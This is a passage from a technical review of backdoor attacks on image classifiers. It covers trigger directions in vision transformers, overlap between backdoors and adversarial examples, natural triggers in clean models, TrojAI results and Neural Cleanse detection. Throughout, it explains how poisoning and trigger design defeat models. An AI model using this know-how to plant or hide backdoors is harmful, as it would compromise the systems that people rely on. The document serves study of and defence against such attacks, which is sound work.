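Early researchers looked for the backdoor in individual units. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) compared average activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored face-recognition network. Some units, known as backdoor neurons, were almost inactive on clean faces but became active when the trigger appeared. The defence removed units gradually, starting with those least active on clean images. The backdoor stopped working once 68 to 82 per cent of the layer's units were gone. Accuracy on clean faces stayed close to its original level, so a network evidently has plenty of capacity that its normal task doesn't need.

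A backdoor can also be activated without its trigger. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) reports that small, deliberately chosen changes to the neurons made backdoored networks show the backdoor behaviour on images without a trigger. Such changes also affected clean networks, but much less.

In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) analysed directions instead of single units. A layer with 512 units represents each image as 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space can combine many units. The researchers split the activations into a part that is sensitive to the trigger and a part that depends on the image's ordinary content. They argue that once the first part takes the value the trigger produces, the model gives the target class whatever the second part contains. This is the closest thing to a formal definition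 of an override. It follows largely from assuming that the attack works on almost every image, so it describes the output better than it describes the computation behind it.

### The trigger direction

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues tested the role of such a direction in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026). Their vision transformers keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each tile of the image. An additional class token collects information from the whole image, and the model computes its answer from that token after the last block. Each of the network's 12 blocks takes the current tokens as input and changes them only by adding its own output, so we can ask what the trigger adds.

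They took clean images xᵢ, made a triggered copy T(xᵢ) of each, and averaged the difference in activations at a given layer:

r = (1/n) Σ [ a(T(xᵢ)) − a(xᵢ) ]

Here a(x) stands for the activations that image x produces, and n is the number of pairs. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each image and leaves the effect the trigger has on all of them. The result, r, is the trigger direction. Computing it requires the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have, so Karayalçin and colleagues present the method as a research tool rather than a defence.

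They used the direction in two ways. In steering, they left the weights alone and changed the activations during a run, adding r to clean images or subtracting it from triggered ones. In weight orthogonalisation, they changed the model permanently. For r̂, the trigger direction scaled to length one, they replaced each weight matrix W that adds to the running total with

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The second term is the part of the matrix's output along r̂. Once it is removed, no block can write in the trigger direction, though each can still write in every other direction.

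The table gives averages, in per cent, over 33 models in which the original attack worked at least 90 per cent of the time. The models cover three sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). In the steering rows, the first column gives the share of clean images that moved to the target class after the researchers added r.

| | Images sent to the target class | Triggered images given their true class | Clean accuracy |
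|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 97.7 | 2.1 | 82.8 |
| Steering, class token only | 67.6 | 21.3 | – |
| Steering, all tokens | 93.7 | 53.8 | – |
| Orthogonalised model | 6.7 | 64.7 | 82.0 |

Adding the direction at every token imitated the trigger almost perfectly. Removing it from the weights cut the average attack success rate from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent and reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. Most of the remaining success came from the blended Hello Kitty trigger in the CIFAR-100 models, where its success rate at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent fell only from 99.5 to 53.9 per cent. Every other attack's success rate fell below 5 per cent. One direction may not capture all of the blended trigger, because it covers the whole image and looks different in each tile, but the same trigger did disappear from the CIFAR-10 models.

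The small loss of clean accuracy is a little misleading, because each class makes up only 1 per cent of the CIFAR-100 test images. A model that never predicts the target class has an attack success rate of zero, yet its average accuracy barely falls. In the CIFAR-100 models with a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, orthogonalisation reduced the share of genuine target-class images recognised correctly from 75 to 14 per cent for the warping attack WaNet, and from 90 per cent to zero for TrojanNN, which uses a patch computed from an existing model.

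The damage was milder on TinyImageNet at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, where the TrojanNN model still recognised 88 per cent of target-class images, down from 92. Even the CIFAR-100 model that could no longer recognise the target class at all gave 55.7 per cent of triggered images their true label, up from 0.3 per cent. So the direction carries the trigger's effect, but in some models it also carries much of the ordinary evidence for the target class.

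The final layer makes that overlap easier to understand. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues computed the same kind of direction in ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Multiplying it by the final layer's weights gave a large score for the target class and small scores for the others. As they moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7 per cent to about 90 per cent at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100 per cent at the end.

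The smooth curve fits a trigger that supplies a large amount of ordinary-looking evidence better than one that switches on a separate process, but it can't rule out a switch. A switch would produce a jump in each image, and averaging could hide those jumps because individual images changed at different points, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7 of the distance. The final layer also turns scores into probabilities with a smooth function, so any steady increase in one score would give a similar curve.

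### Patches and faint patterns at different depths

Steering one layer at a time shows where the network has recognised the trigger. For a trigger that stays the same in every image, such as a patch or the Hello Kitty overlay, steering all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. This is only limited evidence of early recognition, because the average difference used for steering in the first layers is little more than the trigger's own pixels, so adding it is much like pasting the trigger into the picture. For triggers that vary from image to image, steering with a fixed vector in the early layers did not reach the attack's normal success rate.

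The class token is more informative, since a trigger has to reach it to affect the answer. Changing this token alone had almost no effect in the early layers, but the success rate then rose sharply over two or three layers. This rise came earlier for the faint triggers than for the static ones. With SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each picture, the effect began at about layer 5 or 6 on all three sets of images. Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the test on two other transformer designs and again found that a BadNets patch affected the final summary only in the last few layers, while WaNet affected it from around the middle.

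Their explanation is that a faint trigger disturbs every tile a little, so the network can detect it in each tile separately and soon pass the result on. A patch or a fixed overlay requires detectors that depend on position, and the network has to combine their results before passing anything on. This would also explain why the depth depended more on the kind of trigger than on the dataset or the poisoning rate.

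The way information reaches the class token also differs. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, and each head assigns every tile a weight that determines how much the tile contributes. On clean images, different heads give the most weight to different tiles. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that with a patch trigger, nearly all heads put their weight on the patch. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, some heads spread their weight over almost every tile while others concentrated on a few. Both effects were usually strongest in the deeper layers. A score for how much the heads overlap flagged at least 90 per cent of triggered images in each of three patch attacks, but none in an attack with a blended trigger.

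An adversarial patch could also concentrate attention in this way in a clean model. In TrojViT, one of the three patch attacks, the attacker changes only the final classification layer, not the attention layers. The attention heads still focused on the patch in about 90 per cent of triggered images, because the attacker had optimised the patch to attract them. Huang and colleagues draw the same conclusion about adversarial examples that influence attention, though their experiments covered only backdoor attacks.

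### Do adversarial examples use the backdoor?

A backdoored network's learned response to the trigger might also make it easier for an adversarial example to cause a wrong answer. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this effect in convolutional networks using untargeted adversarial examples, which may receive any wrong label. For a clean CIFAR-10 model, the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes. For models with a WaNet backdoor, more than 40 per cent of the adversarial examples were classified as the attacker's target class, whichever class that was.

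Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found the same tendency with other triggers and images, even when the backdoor moved each image to the next class instead of to one fixed class. They also compared activations in the last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between a triggered image and an adversarial example of the same image was 0.75 to 0.97, depending on the attack, when the example was made for the backdoored model, and 1.60 to 2.64 when it was made for a clean model. They suggest that the search for a perturbation tends to find and activate the backdoor neurons. Some removal methods build on this similarity.

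The distances are weaker evidence than they appear, because images that receive the same label tend to have similar features in the last convolutional layer. A plot by Niu and colleagues shows genuine images of the target class in the same region as the triggered images and the adversarial examples. The similarity could therefore come from the shared label rather than from the network processing triggered images and adversarial examples in the same way.

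They also offer a proof for linear classifiers, which gives a lower limit on how closely the perturbation's direction matches the trigger's. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, the limit calculated from their formula never exceeds 0.38, however many images are poisoned. This shows a real tendency to align, but it guarantees only that the angle between the two is about 67 degrees or less, which falls well short of their reading that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger.

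How closely a perturbation imitates a trigger also depends on the type of perturbation budget. In the invented linear classifier from earlier, an attacker had raised 48 weights from 0.001 to 0.1. If the budget limits only the perturbation's total length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the best perturbation is proportional to the weights, and about 76 per cent of its squared length falls on the 48 trigger inputs. If the budget instead caps the change to each input separately, as in the usual PGD attack, those inputs provide only 3 per cent of the perturbation's effect. A small cap per pixel thus makes it hard to imitate a bright patch, but leaves room to imitate a faint pattern. The type of budget can't fully explain the earlier findings, because Niu and colleagues report the same tendency under both kinds.

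Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the experiment on vision transformers. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that the models assigned to the target class at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. The BPP attack uses a reduced number of colour levels as its trigger. The last row shows the percentage expected if the adversarial examples were spread evenly over the wrong classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
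|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 19.6 | 7.6 | – |
| TrojanNN (patch) | 17.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Blended overlay | 19.5 | 0.2 | – |
| SSBA (faint, varies by image) | 15.9 | 0.1 | 69.5 |
| WaNet (warp) | 37.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| BPP (colour levels) | 20.5 | 41.5 | – |
| Even spread | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The CIFAR-10 results point in the same direction as the earlier work, though most are well below 40 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the tendency nearly vanishes for three of the six attacks. With BadNets and WaNet, the target class still attracted more adversarial examples than an even spread would give it, but some other classes attracted about as many. Only BPP clearly stands out. A large number of classes doesn't always remove the effect, as SSBA reached 69.5 per cent on TinyImageNet. But the effect also depends on the particular model, since the SSBA figure was 3.8 per cent at a poisoning rate of 5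 per cent.

A perturbation can push an image into the target class without using the backdoor. To check for this, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare the change each perturbation made to the class token with the trigger direction. The measure is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The clearest contrast was on CIFAR-100, again at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent. For WaNet, adversarial examples that reached the target class had an average similarity of 0.68 at layer 6, against −0.13 for the rest. For BadNets, the two averages were 0.05 and 0.06. The BadNets examples began to resemble the trigger only near the end of the network, where any evidence for the target class would look similar.

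This supports the idea that PGD can exploit a faint trigger inside the network but mostly misses a visible one, though the pattern isn't strict. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's target class attracted over a third of adversarial examples, but the similarity of those examples to the trigger direction in the middle layers averaged only about 0.2 and varied widely. Many of them probably reached the class without following the trigger direction.

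Abad and colleagues found no tendency toward the target class in their convolutional networks, even on CIFAR-10. Untargeted PGD produced the target label less often than most others, and in a WaNet model only about 1 per cent of the adversarial examples were assigned to it. They point out that untargeted PGD tends to cross the nearest class boundary, and for most pictures the backdoor region isn't the nearest. These results contradict those of Mu and colleagues, who used the same dataset and a similar type of network.

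The models did differ in quality. Those of Abad and colleagues, which started from weights trained on ImageNet, reached only about 79 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 94 per cent for those of Niu and colleagues. Their WaNet success rate was also lower, at 60 per cent compared with 99.5 per cent. A weak backdoor might explain the WaNet result, but the BadNets trigger used by Abad and colleagues worked 97 per cent of the time and showed no preference either. It seems safest to treat the tendency as a property of particular models, not of backdoors in general.

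### Perturbing an image that already has the trigger

The results are more consistent when the attack starts from a triggered image. The model assigns such an image to the target class, and PGD searches for a small change that makes the model assign it to any other class. Karayalçin and colleagues found that roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images returned to their true class, although the attack did not aim for that class and an even spread across the other classes would have put only about 1 per cent there. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, the share was between 60 and 71 per cent for BadNets, the blended overlay, WaNet and SSBA.

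Inside the network, the perturbation acted in roughly the opposite direction to the trigger. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 models with a 10 per cent poisoning rate, the average similarity between the two directions for images that returned to their true class was −0.82 for BadNets and WaNet and about −0.9 for the blended overlay, SSBA and BPP. Images that ended in some other class showed nearly the same reversal. Undoing the trigger's effect apparently moved images out of the target class, while their remaining features and the rest of the perturbation determined which class they ended in.

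Some of this reversal is unavoidable in the last layer, because an image can't leave the target class without losing evidence for it, so the middle layers are more informative. In the CIFAR-10 models with the same poisoning rate, the similarity at layer 6 was already −0.73 for WaNet but only −0.13 for BadNets, which reached −0.85 four layers later. The reversal therefore appears at about the depth where the network recognises each trigger. Earlier experiments found that PGD needs more steps to change the label of a triggered image than that of a clean one. Having to cancel the trigger direction would explain the extra steps. Some run-time tests count the steps PGD needs.

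### Is it a mode?

For a backdoor with one fixed target class, "mode" describes the network's output better than its computation. The label no longer depends on what the picture shows, but the network must still extract much of that content, because orthogonalisation and small perturbations often restore the true label without adding any information about the correct class. In these models, the trigger seems to outweigh the ordinary evidence rather than replace it.

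Other backdoors come closer to a real change of mode. In one model built by Gu and colleagues, the trigger caused each digit to be classified as the next one, with 9 becoming 0. Adding one fixed vector before the final layer can't do this, because it would change a given digit's score by the same amount in every picture. To turn correctly recognised 3s into 4s, it would have to add more to the score for 4 than to the score for 3. It would also have to add more to 5 than to 4, and so on round the circle until it added more to 3 than to 3 itself, which is impossible.

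The trigger in such a model has to change how the network uses the digit it has recognised. The same must be true of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoor, which switches a model from counting faces to recognising people. Karayalçin and colleagues studied only attacks with a single target class, so their evidence for one controlling direction doesn't extend to these cases.

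## Can a clean model respond to triggers nobody planted?

If a planted trigger works by supplying strong evidence for the target class, ordinary training could give a clean model the same weakness by teaching it to accept some small, easily copied pattern as evidence. The best-known reason to expect this comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which argues that adversarial examples exploit features that help predict the label but that people can't see or make sense of.

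### Useful features that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They scale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over all images. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is also robust if it still points the right way on average after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

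E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Useful features that fail this second condition are non-robust. Ordinary training uses both kinds, because it rewards a model only for predicting labels.

To test whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, the researchers chose a new label for each CIFAR-10 photograph and added a small adversarial perturbation that made a trained network give that label. The resulting training set looks mislabelled, since a picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3 per cent right when the new labels were random, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

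In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that all dogs, for example, became "cat". A network that relied on the visible animal would then get nearly every test photograph wrong, yet accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The perturbations must have contained information that also occurs in real pictures of cats. This helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Among five architectures, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from the perturbed pictures.

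Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network can learn nothing about real images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, and proposes measuring this across several training methods instead of one. Their general usefulness hardly matters to an attacker, because a feature only has to influence the particular model under attack.

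### The trigger as one more feature

A planted trigger fits the same definitions. Suppose that 1 per cent of the images in a two-class training set carry a sticker and the label +1, and that the rest are split evenly between the classes. If the feature is "sticker present", scaled as above, its usefulness E[y · f(x)] is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1. A model learns it for the same reason that it learns fur or ears. Unlike the sticker, fur also predicts the label in clean data, where the sticker never appears.

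Whether the sticker is a robust feature depends on the perturbation budget. A change of 8/255 per input can't create a bright sticker, so under that budget the feature may be robust. If the adversary is allowed to paste patches, the feature is non-robust, because the adversary can add the sticker to any picture.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) also describes a trigger as a strong feature of the target class, and examines whether an ordinary dataset could contain one by accident. The test case is a person who wears black eyeglasses in most of their training photographs. A face-recognition network might learn to associate the glasses with that person, and might then misidentify someone else wearing a similar pair.

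Reese and colleagues give an example from aerial photography. Schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do, so a model may learn to treat a pitch as evidence of a school. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base, and the pitch would then be a natural trigger.

They also searched for such weaknesses automatically, using a vision transformer trained on more than a million satellite images. For each class, they compared the error rate on pictures taken under one condition with the rate on all the others. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other times by 14.3 standard errors. This difference is worth investigating, but it doesn't establish a trigger. In a large dataset, a modest difference can amount to many standard errors, and the calculation assumes that the hour is unrelated to the region or the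 cloud cover. The researchers also didn't test whether changing the light in a picture changes its label.

### A search of downloaded models

The broadest evidence for natural triggers comes from Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They say that a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it meets four conditions:

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
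- A transformation g, the trigger, makes the model give the target class.
- The same g works on most inputs, either from every class or from one chosen class.
- A person would still put the transformed input in its original class.

The definition applies regardless of how the weakness arose. Tao and colleagues compare it with a software vulnerability, which is equally exploitable whether a programmer introduced it deliberately or by mistake. Because the fourth condition depends on human judgement, which no formula can capture, they replace it with a limit on distance. For a patch, they limit the number of changed pixels, and for a colour filter, they limit the change in the features that a separate network extracts. They then search for a g that makes the model assign as many images as possible to the target class within this limit.

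They ran this search on 56 models from public sources, 40 of them vision models, and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. The published version by Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, counts 54 models but also reports 315 triggers. One patch for VGG16, an older ImageNet network, changed about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9 per cent of the picture, and made the network assign 93.82 per cent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. The planted trigger they show for comparison covers 4.6 per cent of the picture.

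Their results for 20 clean CIFAR-10 models show which kinds of trigger arise without an attacker. For each model, they tried five or six target classes and reported the highest success rate. The table gives the average and range of these rates, in per cent.

| Kind of trigger | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Half of another picture pasted in | 99.95 | 99.9–100 |
| Faint change that varies by image | 95.5 | 73.5–99.6 |
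| Patch | 88.3 | 75.9–95.5 |
| Blended overlay | 86.4 | 61.3–99.9 |
| Reflection | 79.7 | 60.5–91.9 |
| Colour filter | 68.0 | 29.5–94.4 |
| Warp in the style of WaNet | 31.5 | 18.9–46.4 |

The first row provides little evidence about hidden weaknesses. A person might well say that a picture made of half a car and half an aeroplane shows both, so it hardly meets the fourth condition. The last row is more informative. A planted WaNet trigger can succeed almost every time on CIFAR-10, but the search found nothing close to that in clean models. Tao and colleagues suggest that such twisted lines don't occur in the real world, so ordinary training never teaches a model to respond to them.

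The count of 315 triggers is also hard to interpret as a measure of risk, because looser size limits or more target classes would have raised it. Each kind of trigger had its own size limit, taken from the corresponding planted attack, and some of those limits are generous. The success rates for small patches are better evidence of risk.

### Evidence that the data is responsible

If natural triggers come from features of the training data, they should work on other models trained on the same data. Tao and colleagues computed triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks together and tried them on five others. Most succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, although one colour-style trigger worked only about half the time on three of the networks. Changing the training settings had less effect, and the largest drop in success rate, about 20 percentage points, came from training on fewer images at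 a time.

The 2024 version adds a test with three networks, each trained on a random 80 per cent of the data. Triggers computed for one network succeeded on the others between 80.9 and 96.3 per cent of the time, and all the triggers consisted mostly of blue pixels. The networks seem to have learned the same shortcut, treating blue as evidence for the target class. However, any two of the subsets share about four fifths of their images, so the test is not fully independent. It shows that the trigger doesn't depend on a few particular pictures, but a separately collected dataset would give stronger evidence.

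This evidence bears on what counts as a natural trigger. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that read program code, uses the term only for weaknesses rooted in shortcuts that a model learned from clean data, and regards the resemblance to universal perturbations as superficial. The boundary is less clear in vision, because a universal perturbation may exploit the same kind of shortcut, and a search can find a working pattern without showing why it works.

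### Patches on the TrojAI traffic signs

Natural triggers mattered to the TrojAI organisers because they could cause false alarms. Many of the programme's detectors used trigger inversion, a search for a small pattern that sends images to one class, and this search might find a natural trigger in a clean model. Reese and colleagues report a study of the models from round 11, the last round of image classification, which again used synthetic traffic signs placed at random on street scenes. The organisers had trained these models to resist adversarial examples to varying degrees, and the planted triggers were polygons on the sign or colour filters.

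The researchers rebuilt the image generator so they could optimise a patch through it, then attacked both clean and backdoored models. They placed patches in the top right corner of the background or on the sign, using three sizes for each location. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5 to 15 per cent of its area, as the planted polygons did. They repeated every attack five times, with different starting values and a randomly chosen source class.

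Large background patches, 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, worked consistently, even on clean models. The researchers think the model treated such a patch as the main sign in the picture, much as a classifier responded to Brown and colleagues' toaster patch instead of a banana. At 16 pixels, the median success rate was typically below 20 per cent, although a few models remained vulnerable. Small patches worked better on the sign than in the background.

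Overall, success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models, but small and medium patches on the sign sometimes succeeded much more often in the backdoored ones. Among the small patches that succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, the optimisation had often recovered the backdoor. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73 per cent of these patches sent images to the same label as that trigger, and most also looked like it. When the source class had none, 18 per cent led to a label that some planted trigger used.

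The researchers then removed every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. The remaining patches had similar success rates on clean and backdoored models. No small patch on the sign exceeded 80 per cent, while planted triggers worked almost 100 per cent of the time. (The paper's sentence about the 80 per cent limit refers to patches that do share a class with a planted trigger. This must be a slip, since those are the patches that exceeded it.) Reese and colleagues conclude that natural and planted triggers are effectively different classes of attack, but add that natural triggers can still reach worrying success rates.

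The filter also removed patches that made the model predict a planted trigger's target class in some other way, which may have lowered the rates for backdoored models. It can't have affected the clean models, which had no planted triggers.

The researchers also tested whether any patch would work by replacing the optimised pattern with random noise, plain black or a traffic sign that the model hadn't learned. In the background, noise and black had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign was much less effective than the optimised pattern. On the traffic sign, black was the most effective of the three replacements, perhaps because it hides part of the sign. At the smallest size, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always stayed below 10 per cent. The pattern therefore matters, and covering part of a sign explains only some of the errors.

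### False alarms and adversarial training

The organisers separately looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly judged to be backdoored. These made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models in most rounds. They compared each group's training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size.

In round 4, another image round, the only setting that stood out was the strength of adversarial training. The misjudged models tended to have been trained with adversarial examples that had a larger perturbation budget. The same setting stood out in round 5, which used text. But round 4 had only six misjudged models out of 144, the pattern didn't appear in every round, and detectors correctly cleared many other models with equally strong adversarial training.

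Nobody has shown that adversarial training creates natural triggers, or that those triggers then cause false alarms. The organisers didn't check whether the misjudged models had natural triggers. The patch study can't show this either, because it used round 11, where most detectors misjudged only one of 108 clean models. Reese and colleagues conclude from the patch study that natural triggers did not distort the programme's scores. That seems fair for round 11, but the rounds with more false alarms remain untested.

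If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial training should help, because it discourages a model from relying on non-robust features. But it does so only for the type and size of change used in training. A model trained to resist faint changes across the whole image may still respond strongly to a patch.

### Why the two studies disagree

Tao and colleagues found small patches that worked more than 90 per cent of the time in clean models, while the TrojAI study found none on the signs that worked more than 80 per cent of the time. Differences between the models probably explain much of the gap. Most of Tao and colleagues' models had no protection against adversarial examples, whereas the TrojAI organisers had deliberately strengthened theirs. When Tao and colleagues tried five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, patches still succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time at the weaker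 levels of training. A rate a little above 70 per cent is compatible with the TrojAI result. At the strongest level, a patch had to exceed their size limit to work, but the network's clean accuracy was only 56.1 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for a normal one.

The task also seems to matter, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only one model per task. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports a search for triggers in three clean models, in which the best patterns worked on 73.7 per cent of German traffic signs, 81.4 per cent of handwritten digits and 90.5 per cent of faces. The figure for signs is below the TrojAI ceiling, while the one for faces is close to Tao and colleagues' results.

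Tao and colleagues also had an advantage in placement, because their search could choose which pixels to change and keep them fixed, while a TrojAI patch had to stay on a sign whose position varied. But in their tests, triggers that moved from image to image averaged 83.6 per cent, only about five points less than fixed patches, so placement alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The TrojAI patches also had to fit the sign and the appearance of the generated scenes. Neither group ran its search on the other's models, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

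The TrojAI ceiling therefore applies to small patches on fairly robust traffic-sign models, not to ordinary ImageNet networks, where a natural trigger can be about as reliable as many planted ones.

### Telling a planted trigger from a natural one

Intent is what distinguishes a planted trigger from an unplanted one, but nobody can measure intent in a network's weights. Intent matters to a buyer deciding whether to trust a supplier. For someone who only wants to know whether the model is safe to use, a patch that works 94 per cent of the time is a problem whether or not anyone planted it.

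How reliably a trigger works can be measured, and within TrojAI this was a good way to tell planted triggers from natural ones. TrojAI's planted triggers were so reliable partly because the organisers designed them to be. In general, the reliability of planted and natural triggers overlaps. For example, Wenger and colleagues' planted earrings worked less often than the natural patch for VGG16.

Planted triggers also seem to be stronger in that they better survive having other pictures laid over them. STRIP, a run-time test, overlays an input with other pictures and flags it if the label stays the same, as it tends to with a planted trigger. Tao and colleagues found that in 17 of 20 ImageNet models, STRIP missed at least 20 per cent of images with a natural patch trigger. They explain that a natural trigger consists of normal features, which get lost among those of the added pictures. Pruning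 units that are inactive on clean images also left natural patches as effective as before, presumably because no unit responds only to the trigger.

The best way to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones seems to be whether the attacker can freely choose the pattern. Gao and colleagues also used this test to distinguish planted triggers from universal patches. Searches of clean models failed to find warping triggers, which shows that some patterns are almost entirely unavailable to an attacker who can't change the model. The distinction isn't perfect, because attackers who poison very few images, as Feng and colleagues did, also use optimisation to choose the trigger, and a natural trigger can be an ordinary object, like the football pitch.

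This difference suggests that a defender can check a suspicious pattern by trying it on other models trained separately for the same task. A natural trigger often works on those too, whereas an arbitrary planted one should fail. The check doesn't work if the attacker poisoned a public dataset that all the models share. Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that, without assumptions about the data, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature.

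## How can a backdoored model be recognised when the trigger is unknown?

A buyer who receives a model usually has its weights, some clean labelled images and enough computing power for tests. The buyer doesn't know what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker chose, and trying patterns one by one is impractical because almost anything could be a trigger. Most detection methods therefore look for a side effect of the backdoor. Some, called trigger inversion, search for an input pattern that is suspiciously effective at changing the model's predictions. Others look for unusual values in the weights.

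### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known inversion method. For each class, the defender finds the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class, then looks for a class that needs a far smaller change than the rest. Making a clean model classify every picture as a speed-limit sign takes a large change, because the pictures differ from such signs in many ways. If the model has a backdoor that targets that class, adding the trigger is enough, so the smallest change can't be larger than the trigger. Every other class still needs a large change.

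Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with a pattern Δ, which gives the colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The number sets how strongly the pattern covers the picture at that point:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel, and where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was. A sticker needs only these two values, but the values in between let the search adjust the mask gradually by following the gradient. For a candidate class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

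L(θ, x′, t) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. The first part is the loss for class t, which falls as more images receive that label. In the second part, |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so a large trigger costs more than a small one. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99 per cent of the images end up in class t. Otherwise a small mask might only mean that the pattern doesn't work.

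Neural Cleanse runs a search similar to the one used to make an adversarial patch, but it tries to shrink the mask while holding the success rate fixed, rather than raise the success rate of a patch of fixed size. Running the search once per class gives the defender a list of mask sizes.

### Deciding which mask is too small

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has ten classes and the searches return masks of these sizes:

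95, 102, 98, 110, 105, 99, 101, 97, 104, 18

The median is 100. The distances from it are 5, 2, 2, 10, 5, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 82, and their median is 3.5. This is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely the sizes usually scatter. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution and gives about 5.2. The anomaly index of each class is its distance from the median divided by 5.2, which is about 15.8 for the last class. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose index is above 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median.

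The ordinary mean and standard deviation would work badly here, because the value 18 affects both. It pulls the mean down to 93 and raises the standard deviation to 25, so it lies only about 3 standard deviations from the mean. With ten classes, no value can lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, however small it is.

If the mask of 18 were 75 instead, the median and the scaled deviation would stay the same, and the index would be about 4.8, which is still high enough to flag the class. But a mask three quarters of the usual size is weak evidence of a backdoor, since a natural trigger in a clean model could easily produce one. The class stands out only because the masks for the other nine are so close in size. The test can also miss a backdoor. If the scaled deviation were 50 instead of 5.2, a mask of 18 would have an index of 1.6, and the class would not be flagged.

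The cut-off of 2 comes from the normal distribution, where about 95 per cent of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Later papers such as *BELT* (2023) treat an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95 per cent that the model is backdoored, which doesn't follow. Even if the sizes for a clean model were normally distributed, each class would have about a 2.3 per cent chance of falling that far below the mean. With ten independent classes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21 per cent. The probability that a flagged model is backdoored also depends on how common backdoored models are.

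### How well it worked in 2019

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. In four of the backdoored models, the trigger was a white square covering roughly 1 per cent of the picture, and the attacker had added it to 10 to 20 per cent of the training images. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7 per cent of the picture. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one.

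In the backdoored models, the method also flagged some classes the attacker had not targeted, including 23 in a model that recognised 1,283 people. That is close to the 29 expected by chance, which is 2.3 per cent of 1,283. The researchers regard these extra flags as a useful warning about vulnerable classes, but the flags make it harder to tell which class the attacker chose.

The recovered patterns activated the backdoor more than 97.5 per cent of the time. For the white squares, they appeared in the right place but were smaller than the originals, covering about 12 pixels instead of 16 on the digits and 171 instead of 576 on one set of faces. For the other two models, they appeared elsewhere in the picture and were about one-eleventh and one-sixth the size of the real triggers, but they still activated the same internal units as those triggers. A recovered pattern can therefore show that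 a model has a weakness without showing what the attacker's trigger looks like.

The search is slow for models with many classes. It took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for the 1,283 people, and up to 17 days for a larger network with 2,622 classes. A faster version stopped all the searches early and finished only the 100 most promising, plus 100 random ones to estimate the normal scatter. It took 1.3 hours and gave nearly the same index.

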